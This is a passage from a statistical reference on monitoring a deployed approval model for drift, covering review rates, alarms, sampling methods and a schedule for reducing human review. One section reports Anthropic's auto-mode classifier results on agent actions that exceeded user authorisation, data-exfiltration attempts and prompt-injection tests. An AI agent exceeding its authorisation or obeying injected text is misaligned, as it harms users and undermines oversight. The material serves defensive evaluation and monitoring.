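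Using the less strict limit also requires knowing the original miss rate. If the rate was already 0.2% when monitoring began, false alarms would be much more frequent than planned. The table's figures are therefore a cautious starting point, which the operator can shorten after measuring the original rate and simulating the chart.

### Smaller rises take longer

Smaller rises give less evidence per label, so they take longer to detect, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes. The next table uses a review rate of 1%, the same limit on false alarms, and a chart designed for the rate after each rise.

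| New miss rate | Labels needed | Days to detection | Extra misses a day | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 106,000 | 106 | 50 | 5,300 |
| 0.2% | 29,800 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 0.4% | 4,500 | 4.5 | 300 | 1,350 |
| 1% | 820 | 0.8 | 900 | 740 |

The smaller drifts let through more extra misses in total because they last so much longer. For a small rise above the tolerated rate τ, the evidence per label is roughly:

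G ≈ (new rate − τ)² ÷ 2τ

Halving a small rise in the miss rate makes the detection delay about four times as long. Half as many extra misses occur each day, so the total before detection roughly doubles.

The chart is of little use for detecting a rise to 0.15%, because detection would take more than 100 days and the operator has agreed to accept a false alarm every 100 days. If such a rise matters, the operator needs a higher review rate. Otherwise, they can set τ at 0.15% and use the alarm only for larger changes.

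### What a clean sample rules out

If reviewers find no misses in n randomly chosen approvals, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three."

To derive it, look for the miss rate q at which a clean sample still has a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no misses in a sample of 1,000 approvals, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.3%. This rules out the drifted rate of 0.4%, but the service could still be making up to 300 misses a day. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if reviewers find one miss in n approvals, and to 6.3/n if they find two. One miss in 1,000 therefore gives a limit of 0.47%, which is too high to rule out the drifted rate.

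The operator has to choose the sample before seeing the results. Even after the drift, 1.8% of daily samples of 1,000 contain no misses, so anyone who searches a few months of records will probably find one. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every miss. If they notice only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, finding no misses in a sample of 1,000 supports only an upper bound of about 2.2% on the miss rate.

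Repeated tests can make a sample look larger than it is. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, in which text in a web page or file is meant to take control of the agent. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. But if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the sample is closer to 72 cases, and the limit is about 4%.

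The result is also weak evidence of how much auto mode contributed. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against these models was only 0.09%. At that rate, about half of all runs of 720 attempts would have no successes even without auto mode.

### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic's figures for dangerous actions that auto mode fails to block come from several different tests, and the 95% intervals below follow from the number of cases:

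| Test | Cases | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions that exceeded the user's authorisation | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not published | 7% | Unknown |

The first test is the closest to ordinary use, and Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is also the least precise, with an interval of 9% to 30%. If 1,000 of a service's daily requests were bad, that would mean between 90 and 300 misses a day. An operator who used this test as a baseline couldn't tell whether a later figure of 250 misses a day was an increase. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side would take about 1,350 real cases.

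Such cases are hard to collect because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. Anthropic took its 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the test, and the interval doesn't account for them. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, the real miss rate could be higher than 17%.

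The classifier's miss rate could rise if users started giving vaguer instructions, even if the agent and the classifier stayed the same. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not authorised a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

The larger tests have narrower intervals, but their cases are invented. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a held-out set of attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from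 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Harmless actions are much easier to collect than harmful ones. The 0.4% rate of false blocks comes from 10,000 real tool calls, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Operators will usually know much more about how often a model blocks harmless actions than about how often it allows harmful ones.

### Balancing reviews against misses

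More reviews cost more but shorten the time that a drifted model keeps running. The following simple model, made for this reference, balances the two. It uses these quantities:

- r is the number of approvals people review each day
- c is the cost of one review
- d is the number of harmful drifts per day
- m is the number of extra misses a day during a drift
- k is the cost of one miss
- N is the number of labels needed to detect the drift

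Each drift lasts N/r days before the alarm, so the average daily cost is:

cost = c × r + d × (N/r) × m × k

The first term grows with r and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

r = √(d × m × k × N / c)

Suppose the model drifts once a year, and each drift causes 300 extra misses a day until reviewers have collected the 4,500 labels needed to detect it. If each miss costs $20 and each review costs $1, the total cost is lowest at about 272 reviews a day, or 0.27% of approvals.

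| Reviews a day | Cost of reviews | Average cost of extra misses | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $740 | $840 |
| 272 | $272 | $272 | $544 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $74 | $1,074 |
| 5,000 | $5,000 | $15 | $5,015 |

At 272 reviews a day, detection takes about 16 days and the drift causes nearly 5,000 extra misses. At $20 each, those misses cost about $99,000 a year, the same as the reviews.

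The frequency of drift, the size of the rise, the cost of a miss and the cost of a review are all guesses. An operator could work out the cost of a review from reviewers' pay and working speed. The frequency of drift is much harder to estimate, because a service that has rarely checked its approvals doesn't know how many drifts it has had. The figure of 4,500 labels comes from the formula above, but it depends on the guessed size of the rise.

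Because of the square root, the best rate is less sensitive to these guesses. If drifts happen four times a year instead of once, the best rate only doubles, to 544 reviews a day. Choosing twice or half the best rate raises the total cost by 25%.

Some changes to the inputs still matter:

| Change | Best number of reviews a day |
|---|---|
| The operator tunes the alarm limit, so about 900 labels are enough | 120 |
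| The miss rate rises only to 0.2% | 400 |
| One miss in 10,000 costs $1 million | 670 |
| Reviewers notice only 13.6% of misses and never reject good requests | 740 |

The smaller drift in the second row justifies more reviews, even though it does less harm each day, because it would otherwise go on for so long. In the third row, the rare disasters add $100 to the average cost of a miss. An operator who can't afford even one such disaster shouldn't rely on an average, and should have people approve the most dangerous kinds of request in advance.

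The formula also leaves out several factors. Each false alarm takes time to investigate, and the operator may need days to fix the approval model after a real one. A fixed delay, such as two weeks to get a verdict, adds the same loss at every review rate, so it doesn't change which rate is best. If customers would report the misses anyway, the drift would end sooner and fewer reviews would be worthwhile. If reviewers can undo the misses they find, each review is worth more than the formula implies.

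### Choosing which approvals to review

These figures assume that people review approvals chosen completely at random, so most of their effort goes to requests that are almost certainly fine. The operator can select doubtful requests more often, as long as they record each request's chance of review and weight the verdicts accordingly.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine two ways of doing this. The method works as follows:

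1. Divide the approvals into groups using something known in advance, such as the tool involved.
2. Give each group a number of reviews in proportion to its size.
3. Within each group, choose requests with a probability proportional to sᵅ, where s is a measure of how doubtful each request is and α is usually between 0.25 and 1.
4. Weight each miss to correct for the unequal chances, and combine the groups.

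The estimate is:

estimated miss rate = Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) × Σᵢ zᵢ × pⱼ(i) / qⱼ(i)

For group j, wⱼ is its share of all approvals and nⱼ is its number of reviews. For each reviewed request i, zᵢ is 1 if it was a miss and 0 otherwise. The last fraction is the request's chance of selection in a purely random draw from the group, pⱼ(i), divided by its actual chance, qⱼ(i). As with the earlier weighting, the estimate is right on average if every request has some chance of selection.

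Grouping prevents one day's sample from containing, by chance, too many requests from one tool and too few from another. Weighting by score sends reviewers to the requests most likely to be misses. Grouping can interfere with this weighting when most errors are in one small group. Plain importance sampling, which skips the grouping, would send many reviews to that group, while proportional allocation limits its share of reviews to its share of requests. The approval service shouldn't use its score bands as groups, because the 1% band would again receive only 23 of the 1,000 daily reviews.

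Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets. They measured its efficiency, which is how much it reduced the average squared error of the estimate compared with random sampling. An efficiency of 6 means that 500 labels chosen with the method are as informative as 3,000 random ones.

| Data, with error rate and number of labels | Groups only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
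| Industrial classifier, 0.44%, 500 labels | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Industrial classifier, 0.44%, 2,500 labels | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.99%, 100 labels | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer, 2.5%, 50 labels | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Credit default, 19%, 500 labels | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The industrial classifier is the most relevant, because its error rate is close to the approval service's rate after the drift. The gains are large there and on MNIST but modest on the credit data, where errors are common enough that a random sample finds plenty of them. The combined method isn't always best. On another set of handwritten digits, scores alone had an efficiency of 3.4 with 80 labels, compared with 2.2 for the combined method.

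These tests measured how precisely each method estimates a fixed error rate, not how quickly it detects a change. The researchers tried several ways of grouping and scoring the cases and included representative ones in the published table, but an operator would have to choose one before knowing which worked.

### A minimum rate in every group

Choosing requests for review by score is risky because the model's scores may be wrong. In the running example, the new bad requests score 1%, higher than most approvals, so reviewers would see more of them than in a random sample. But the next kind of drift might produce bad requests that score only 0.02%, which reviewers would be less likely to see.

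The next table gives the standard error of the estimated number of daily misses when the true number is 400 and people review 1,000 approvals. It assumes that every group has the same mix of scores.

| How the operator chooses approvals | New bad requests score 1% | New bad requests score 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 200 |
| In proportion to the score (α = 1) | 117 | 404 |
| In proportion to its square root (α = 0.5) | 99 | 215 |
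| Half at random, half by the square root | 120 | 199 |

With α = 1, a request scored 1% is 50 times as likely to be reviewed as one scored 0.02%. This helps with the first kind of drift but makes the estimate much worse for the second, because reviewers see few of the new bad requests and each one they find gets a large weight in the estimate. Using the square root of the score (α = 0.5) reduces the ratio to about seven.

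Choosing half of the sample at random is safer still, because it gives every approval at least a 0.5% chance of review, however confident the model is. The estimate is as precise as one from 2,800 random reviews if the new requests score 1%, and no less precise than one from a random sample of the same size if they score 0.02%.

The betting alarm from the previous section can use these weighted labels too. For a miss, the operator sets L to the miss's weight instead of 1. The weighted labels still average to the true miss rate, so the limit on false alarms still holds. With the best bet for each case, evidence grows about three times as fast as with random sampling if the new requests score 1%, and slightly faster if they score 0.02%.

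A minimum rate can still leave some groups with too few reviews to judge separately. Under the half-and-half arrangement, about 810 of the 1,000 daily reviews go to the 94,700 approvals that score 0.02%. If reviewers find no misses among them, the upper limit by the rule of three is still about 350 misses a day in that group. Checking smaller groups takes much longer. To show that the miss rate is below 1% for each of 100 equally busy customers, reviewers need 300 reviews per customer with no misses, or 30,000 in total, which takes a month at 1,000 a day.

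### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Another way to get more information from human labels is to have a second model judge the approvals. A language model could read all 100,000 in a day, but its mistakes would distort a simple count of its rejections. Zhang, Cai and colleagues correct for these mistakes in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

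The method uses the machine's verdicts on a large number of cases and compares them with human verdicts on a few:

estimated miss rate = η × machine's rate on the unlabelled cases + (human rate − η × machine's rate) on the labelled cases

The operator chooses η, which sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. With η = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With η = 1, it is the human rejection rate plus the difference between the machine's rejection rates on unlabelled and human-reviewed approvals. For example, if the machine rejects 0.5% of the day's unlabelled approvals, and rejects six of the 1,000 that people also review while the reviewers reject five, the estimate is 0.5% + (0.5% − 0.6%), or 0.4%. This is lower than the human rate because the machine rejected a larger share of the human sample, which shows that the sample happened to contain slightly too many suspicious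 requests.

The estimate is right on average even if the machine is inaccurate, as long as people label a random sample and the operator chooses η before seeing the new data. An accurate machine makes the estimate less variable. Suppose it catches 80% of the 400 misses and wrongly rejects 180 good requests a day. With the best η, about 0.63, the standard error falls from 200 misses to 140, which is about the same reduction as doubling the number of human reviews.

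If the judge detects none of the 300 new bad requests, the standard error falls only to about 194, but the estimate still averages 400. That unchanged average is the main advantage over the label-free methods, which can show no problem when every model makes the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues build this estimate into the monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed for human labels alone. The modified monitor keeps the same kind of limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

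In the experiments, each step provided one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. One test monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with harder questions from step 200. Another monitored an image classifier as the pictures became noisier.

| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with machine labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |
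| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |

The delay between the error passing the limit and the alarm fell by 12% for the language model and 20% for the images. A better judge, GPT-4.1, shortened the language model's delay by about a third, with the alarm coming at about step 450. With a much smaller judge and η fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528, so the machine labels made almost no difference. When η was adjusted from recent data, the alarm with the smaller judge came at step 509.

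The main experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, compared with 5% in the previous section, and included only a short period of good performance before the change. Because the monitor tracks the average error since deployment, it would respond more slowly at a service that had run well for months.

The gains may be smaller still when errors are rare. A human label is either 0 or 1, but the combined estimate can range from −η to 1 + η. The confidence bounds have to allow for this wider range, which offsets some of the benefit of lower variance. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate condition for when the method is faster. For the approval service, with one human label and 100 machine labels per step, this condition suggests that the judge described above would shorten the delay by less than a tenth with the most favourable η, and not at all with the η that minimises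 the variance.

The operator might do better by using the judge to choose which approvals people review. The judge in this example flags 500 approvals a day, including 320 of the 400 misses. If people check all 500 and another 500 chosen at random from the rest, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 126, lower than the 140 from combining the labels. Reviewers also find 320 misses that the operator may be able to undo. If the judge can't recognise the new requests, it flags only 260 approvals, leaving 740 reviews for random checks. The standard error is then about 208, only slightly higher than if the operator had ignored the judge.

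## Changing the review rate as evidence arrives

With a fixed review rate, people check as many approvals in a quiet month as they do during a drift. An operator could instead check few approvals while the model does well and many more when something looks wrong. Factory inspectors have had a rule for this since 1943, when Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published his continuous sampling plan:

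1. Check every case until i cases in a row are sound.
2. Then check only a randomly chosen fraction f.
3. At the first error, go back to checking every case.

If each case has a chance p of being wrong, the average share of cases that people check is:

share checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

Take i = 100 and f = 1%:

| Error rate | Average run of full checking | Average run of 1% checking | Share checked | Errors that pass, per 100,000 cases |
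|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 173 cases | 10,000 cases | 2.7% | 973 of 1,000 |
| 2% | 327 cases | 5,000 cases | 7.1% | 1,858 of 2,000 |

When errors double, inspectors return to full checking sooner and stay there longer, so they check more than twice as many cases. But most errors still pass, and the number that pass nearly doubles.

The plan works even less well for the approval service if the operator keeps the same settings. A run of 100 sound approvals is common both before the drift (90% of the time) and after it (67%), so the average share checked rises only from 1.1% to 1.5%. If the required run is 1,000 sound approvals (i = 1,000), the share rises from 2.7% to 36%. This response is much stronger, but it requires 36,000 reviews a day and still lets through 257 of the 400 daily misses. Even before the drift, reviewers would return to full checking about once a day, because the model's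 normal 0.1% miss rate produces occasional misses.

### Skipping reviews while the evidence is good

DE-CuSum, a "data-efficient" version of the CUSUM chart from 2013, bases the decision on accumulated evidence instead of a single error. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses a simple rule in the same spirit:

1. People check every case. Each error raises a score and each sound case lowers it.
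2. When the score falls below zero, it resets to zero and people skip a fixed number of cases.
3. Checking then resumes.

Suppose the approval service designs the score to distinguish a miss rate of 0.4% from one of 0.1%. A miss adds log(0.004/0.001), or 1.39, to the score, and a correct approval subtracts about 0.003. When the score is zero, one correct approval is enough to begin the next pause. With pauses of 184 approvals, people check one approval in 185 most of the time. When they find a miss, they check every approval until the score falls below zero again, which takes at least 461 correct ones. Before the drift, people check about 1% of approvals on average.

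After the drift, people need 250 checks on average to find a miss, which takes about 46,000 approvals. The score then has roughly a 75% chance of never returning to zero, in which case full checking continues until the alarm. Allowing for failed attempts, the wait averages about 62,000 approvals, or 15 hours. The 4,500 labels needed for the alarm then arrive in about an hour. Detection therefore takes about 16 hours, compared with 4.5 days at a fixed rate of 1%, and the drift causes about 200 extra misses instead of 1,350.

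These figures assume that people can review 4,500 requests in an hour at short notice. If they can review only 5,000 a day, detection takes about a day and a half, which is still three times as fast as with the fixed rate. The rule needs about as many labels as before but collects most of them when they are useful.

A small design error can make a rule like this skip cases when it shouldn't. In one of Cao's experiments, the tolerated error rate was 20.1%, but because of rounding, the score tended to fall whenever the error rate was below about 21.9%. When the error rate rose to 21%, 472 of 500 runs reached a million cases without an alarm. A version with different rounding and no upper limit on the score raised an alarm in every run, after about 104,000 cases on average. The operator should check that the score rises, on average, at every error rate the rule needs to detect.

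### Reviewing when the inputs look unusual

Another approach is to request labels only when an input test raises an alarm. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) describes one such method from 2018, request-and-reverify, which compares the model's recent confidence scores with earlier ones. If the two sets differ enough, people label a batch of cases, and the labels show whether the model has become less accurate.

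The labels prevent the operator from mistaking a harmless shift for a harmful one. But after a change that doesn't affect the inputs, such as the ban on sharing code through public websites, nobody requests labels. The new kind of bad request would probably go unnoticed too, because it barely changes the scores. Ginart and colleagues prove that request-and-reverify has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever input test it uses.

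Their own method, MLDemon, also requests more labels when inputs look unusual, but it never stops requesting them. It ranks the latest anomaly score among all earlier ones and converts the rank into a gap between labels. Unusual inputs lead to short gaps and ordinary inputs to long ones. The labelling budget sets the shortest gap, and the operator's tolerance for error sets the longest:

k_max = (ε − √(log(2/ε) / 2n)) / (nΔ/2)

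Here ε is the tolerated error in the estimated accuracy, n is the number of recent labels in the estimate, and Δ is the most that accuracy can change from one case to the next. The square root allows for sampling error in n labels, and the rest of ε is available for drift. If people label one case in k, the last n labels cover nk cases, so the average label is about nk/2 cases old. Accuracy may have changed by up to nkΔ/2 since that label was made.

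With 1,000 labels, a tolerance of 0.10 and accuracy drifting by at most one millionth per case, sampling error accounts for 0.039 of the tolerance. Dividing the 0.061 left for drift by 0.0005 gives a longest gap between labels of about 122 cases. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some limit, and the current estimate is 0.20 away from that limit, the gap can grow to about 322 cases.

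This example gives a review rate of about 0.8%, which looks manageable for the approval service, but a tolerance of ten percentage points would be useless there. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the square-root term alone exceeds the tolerance unless n is at least 3.8 million. The formula allows for any error rate, so it is far too cautious when errors are rare. The operator could replace the square-root term with a bound designed for rare errors, but the formula would still require a value for Δ, and an attacker who discovers a new kind of bad request can change the miss rate suddenly.

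Ginart and colleagues prove that the worst-case labelling rate grows roughly in proportion to Δ/ε³, so halving the tolerance ε requires about eight times as many labels. In the worst case, no method can do much better, and checking at regular intervals does about as well as MLDemon.

MLDemon's advantage is in more typical cases. Ginart and colleagues compared it with regular checking and request-and-reverify on eight data streams of 1,000 to 20,000 cases:

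- spam in an email inbox
- typists identified by their keystrokes
- rain forecasts in Australia
- emotion recognition, with a growing share of elderly Black people
- face recognition as more people start wearing masks
- photographs from an older and a newer collection
- two artificial streams of moving clusters

They measured the trade-off between labels and monitoring error in three ways on each stream. MLDemon did best in 19 of the 24 comparisons and was never more than 22% worse than the best. Request-and-reverify was 62% worse than the best on average and did worse than regular checking in eight comparisons. The minimum rate therefore worsened the trade-off only slightly when the input test was useful and improved it considerably when it wasn't. But the main comparisons tested for falls in accuracy of about ten percentage points and assumed that labels arrive immediately and are always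 right.

### The cost of waiting for the next label

In a November 2026 preprint, Cao examines how much an operator can gain by using inputs to decide when to label. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. Cao used language models to help develop the proofs and reports that every step was then verified.

Suppose people check one case in every 100, and the model starts to fail just after a check. The next 99 cases provide no evidence, however bad they are. A rule that looks only at past labels can vary the gaps, but it learns nothing new between one label and the next. If it can label only a share b of cases while the model is sound, Cao proves that its worst-case delay is at least approximately:

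(log A) / G + 1/b

A sets how rare false alarms must be, and G is the evidence per label, as before. The first term is the delay if people check every case, and the second is the delay added by waiting, about 100 cases at b = 1%. The result applies in the limit of very small review rates and very rare false alarms. Nobody knows whether any rule can reach this minimum.

The proof needs a limit on early false alarms, because a long average run length alone would permit a rule like the coin flip described earlier. With b = 1%, such a rule could raise an alarm immediately 99% of the time and otherwise label everything, with a threshold 100 times as high. It would stay within the labelling budget, and its worst-case delay would include almost no waiting.

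When a harmful change also affects the inputs, an unusual input can trigger labelling before the next scheduled check, which can remove the delay from waiting for that check. Cao proves this for a simple model in which the average input shifts by a fixed amount. The inputs determine only when people label, and the alarm still depends entirely on the labels.

Cao also tested the idea on US census data from 2018. A model trained on Californians to predict income had an error rate of 17.1% on other Californians. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

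The input-based rule compared blocks of about 340 to 400 people with the Californian data. If a block looked unusual, the rule requested every label in the next block. The table gives the average number of cases between the switch from Californian to South Dakotan data and the alarm. Each budget is the share of cases labelled in ordinary Californian data, and each result comes from 500 runs.

| Budget | Random checks | Rule using past labels | Rule using inputs |
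|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82,920 | 4,260 | 1,156 |
| 0.5% | 155,557 | 6,800 | 1,225 |
| 0.2% | 195,950 | 16,706 | 1,293 |

Cao stopped each run 200,000 cases after the change and recorded a delay of 200,000 for runs without an alarm, so the largest delays are underestimates. Checking every case detected the change after 878 cases. At a 1% budget, most of the improvement over random checks came from allowing the review rate to change, and also using the inputs made detection almost four times as fast. The advantage of using inputs grew as the budget shrank. Both adaptive rules could label any number of cases after the change, because the budget only limited labelling under ordinary conditions.

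The results were very different when Cao kept the Californian inputs and reversed 15% of the model's outcomes, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This raised the error rate to 27% without changing the inputs:

| Budget | Rule using past labels | Rule using inputs | Runs with no alarm, rule using inputs | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,906 | 136,060 | 153 of 500 | 9,614 |
| 0.5% | 8,417 | 171,413 | 316 of 500 | 17,597 |
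| 0.2% | 18,957 | 193,622 | 458 of 500 | 41,934 |

The hybrid splits the budget equally between the two rules and requests a label whenever either rule does. When the inputs stayed the same, it took about twice as long to detect drift as the rule using past labels, because only half its budget was useful. When the data switched to South Dakota or two other states where the model did worse, the hybrid's average delay was within 3% of the input-based rule's. Results were similar on a second census task, predicting travel time.

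The rule using inputs requested many labels even when a shift was harmless. When the data switched to DC, where the model made fewer errors, the rule requested more than 99.7% of all labels at every budget. Its reference data came from California, so every block from DC looked unusual. At the approval service, a similar shift would return nearly all 100,000 daily approvals to human review for as long as it lasted. Cao tested a remedy that updates the reference data once enough labels show that the error rate is acceptable. This reduced labelling in DC to about 2% of cases, but it was tested only on the income task.

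The approval service might gain little from the rule that uses inputs. The 300 new requests amount to about one in each block of 350 approvals, which would barely change the block's average. After the ban, the inputs don't change at all. In both cases, the hybrid would have to rely on its labels.

The theoretical delay is also short at this service, because 100 approvals arrive in about a minute and a half. The rule with pauses described earlier waits about 62,000 approvals, more than 600 times as long, because it must find a miss before it starts checking everything. In Cao's artificial data, where errors were much more common, the best rule using only labels still took 33 to 39 times 1/b longer than full checking. The formula therefore gives a minimum delay, and an operator should simulate a particular rule to find its actual delay.

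### Drift confined to one kind of request

Once reviewers find some misses, they can look for more of the same kind. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) divides each round of labels between places where the model has recently been wrong and places nobody has checked for a while.

Their method checks suspect places by picking past cases with a probability proportional to the square of the model's error, then requesting labels for similar cases. It finds neglected places by dividing the possible inputs into cells and drawing one at random. Once monitoring has run long enough, it accepts the drawn cell with a probability equal to the number of rounds since that cell's last check divided by the number of cells. With 100 cells, a cell last checked 30 rounds ago has a 30% chance of being accepted, and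 one last checked 100 or more rounds ago is certain to be. If the method rejects the cell, it draws again.

Pyeon and colleagues recommend using about 20% to 50% of labels to check neglected cells. They suggest the lower end for weak drift in a small region, which takes repeated checks to confirm, and the upper end when there are few clues about where to look. They also prove that the method eventually rechecks every cell, but the proof doesn't limit how long that can take.

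In one simulated example with 20 labels per round, the drift began in round 30, and the labels had concentrated around the affected region by round 38, roughly 160 labels later. The simulations used models that predict a number. The method could also choose any point in the input space, whereas an operator can only review requests that someone has made.

The same division of labels would suit the approval service. After the drift, random checks at b = 1% find about three misses a day among the approvals that score 1%. If the operator then moves half of the 1,000 daily checks to these approvals and keeps the other half random, reviewers will find about 70 misses a day among them.

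Checks that concentrate on suspicious cases are less suitable for retraining. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, studied a classifier that identifies household devices, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. They used 3.8 million traffic records from 21 types of device over more than two years. The cases that a drift detector selected covered only some of the changes in the devices' behaviour, so classifiers retrained on them missed the rest. The researchers got better results by using the detector to decide how many cases to label and choosing the cases at random.

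### Responding to an alarm

An alarm reduces misses only if someone acts on it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Drift2Act, that links monitoring to a list of possible responses. Drift2Act uses unlabelled data to estimate the type of drift. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate.

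If the upper bound is within the tolerated rate, the system continues and may make a simple adjustment, such as recalibrating its scores. If the bound is too high, the system stops acting on its predictions and hands cases to people. It then schedules either a rollback to an earlier version of the model or a full retraining.

The researchers tested this on tissue images from several hospitals, with a tolerated error rate of 20%. They assigned a cost to each response: 0.05 for a label, 0.2 for recalibrating, 0.3 for handing cases to people, 1.5 for returning to an earlier model and 12 for retraining.

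| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Detection delay | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Adapt constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Choose responses without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Choose responses with the upper bound | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

The system that only raised alarms detected drift almost as quickly as the full system, so nearly all of the difference in violations came from what happened after detection. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. However, the published table has no margins of error, and the total costs depend on the prices the researchers chose. They priced handing cases to people at a fortieth of the cost of retraining, but at the approval service it could mean 100,000 extra reviews a day.

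The betting alarm goes off only when labels show that the model is unsound, so it never goes off if people stop reviewing. Drift2Act uses an upper bound and requires evidence that the model is sound, so it hands cases to people when labels are scarce.

This is safer, but it can be impractical when errors are rare. A service that checked 1,000 approvals a day and required the upper bound on the error rate to be at most 0.2% every day would keep sending everything to people, even with a sound model. Cao also notes that a loose upper bound can trigger a handover when the error rate is acceptable. A reasonable compromise is to require a low enough upper bound before reducing review, and to use an alarm to decide when to restore review.

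The right response also depends on the cause of the drift:

| Cause | Response likely to help | Response unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The company has changed a rule | Add the rule as a separate check, then retrain on new verdicts | Returning to an earlier model, which learned the old rule |
| A new kind of bad request has appeared | Send that kind to people, then retrain | Recalibrating, which leaves its score below the threshold |
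| Familiar bad requests have become more common | Correct the scores or lower the threshold | Returning to an earlier model |
| A model update has introduced errors | Return to the earlier model | Waiting for enough labels to retrain |
| Reviewers have become stricter | Clarify the standard and repeat the reviews | Changing the model |

Restoring human review for one kind of request takes far fewer extra reviews than restoring it for everything. If the service sends all 2,300 approvals in the 1% band to people, the queue grows from 3,000 to 5,300 requests a day and, with careful reviewers, misses fall from 400 to 80. Reviewing all 100,000 approvals would also catch those 80, but would take more than 40 times as many extra reviews.

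### A schedule for reducing review

The following schedule applies these ideas to the approval service. It is an example that nobody has tested in practice, and another service would need different numbers. It assumes the model's normal miss rate is 0.1% and the operator wants evidence that the rate is below 0.2% before each reduction in review. The betting alarm still tests for any rise above 0.1%. The reduction test needs a looser limit because no sample can show that a rate of exactly 0.1% is below 0.1%.

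| Stage | Length | Labels in the test | Most misses allowed | Days to detect a rise to 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every request | 1 week | 20,000 | 29 | Not applicable |
| People review 10% of approvals | 1 week | 70,000 | 120 | 0.5 |
| People review 3% of approvals | 1 week | 21,000 | 31 | 1.6 |
| People review 1% of approvals (the floor) | Repeats every 20 days | 20,000 | 29 | 4.5 |

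A model with a true miss rate of 0.2% has at most a 5% chance of passing each test, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes about 98% of the time. The last column uses the same approximation and the same false-alarm limit as the earlier calculations for a fixed review rate.

1. **Prepare.** Write down what counts as a miss, and keep a record of the rules in force at each review. Find out how many extra reviews people could do at a day's notice, and decide which requests could wait if there were too many.
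2. **Run the model without letting it decide.** For the first week, people make every decision and the model only records what it would have done. Careful reviewers then re-examine 20,000 randomly chosen requests that the model would have approved.
3. **Check the reviewers.** Mix in planted cases at every stage, and have a second person look at each rejection. If reviewers catch only 80% of planted misses, the number of misses allowed in 20,000 labels should fall from 29 to 22.
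4. **Reduce review one stage at a time.** Move to the next stage only if the model passes the test at the end of the current one and no alarm has gone off. Each stage lasts at least a week so that it includes both weekdays and weekends. If the model fails, stay at the same rate and collect a new sample instead of adding labels to the failed one.
5. **Stop at the floor.** People continue to check 1,000 randomly chosen approvals a day, however well the model does. Any targeted checks are additional. At a floor of 0.1%, collecting 20,000 labels would take 200 days, and the evidence from the start of the test would be more than six months old by the end.

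Going down from full review to the floor takes at least three weeks. Going back up should be much faster, and each of these events should trigger it:

- **The betting alarm goes off.** Reviewers look for a common feature among the recent misses, and people take over all requests with that feature. If nobody finds one within a day, the whole service returns to 10% review, and people decide the requests that could do the most harm.
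- **The model fails a test at the floor.** The service returns to 3% review. A sound model would fail by chance about once every two and a half years.
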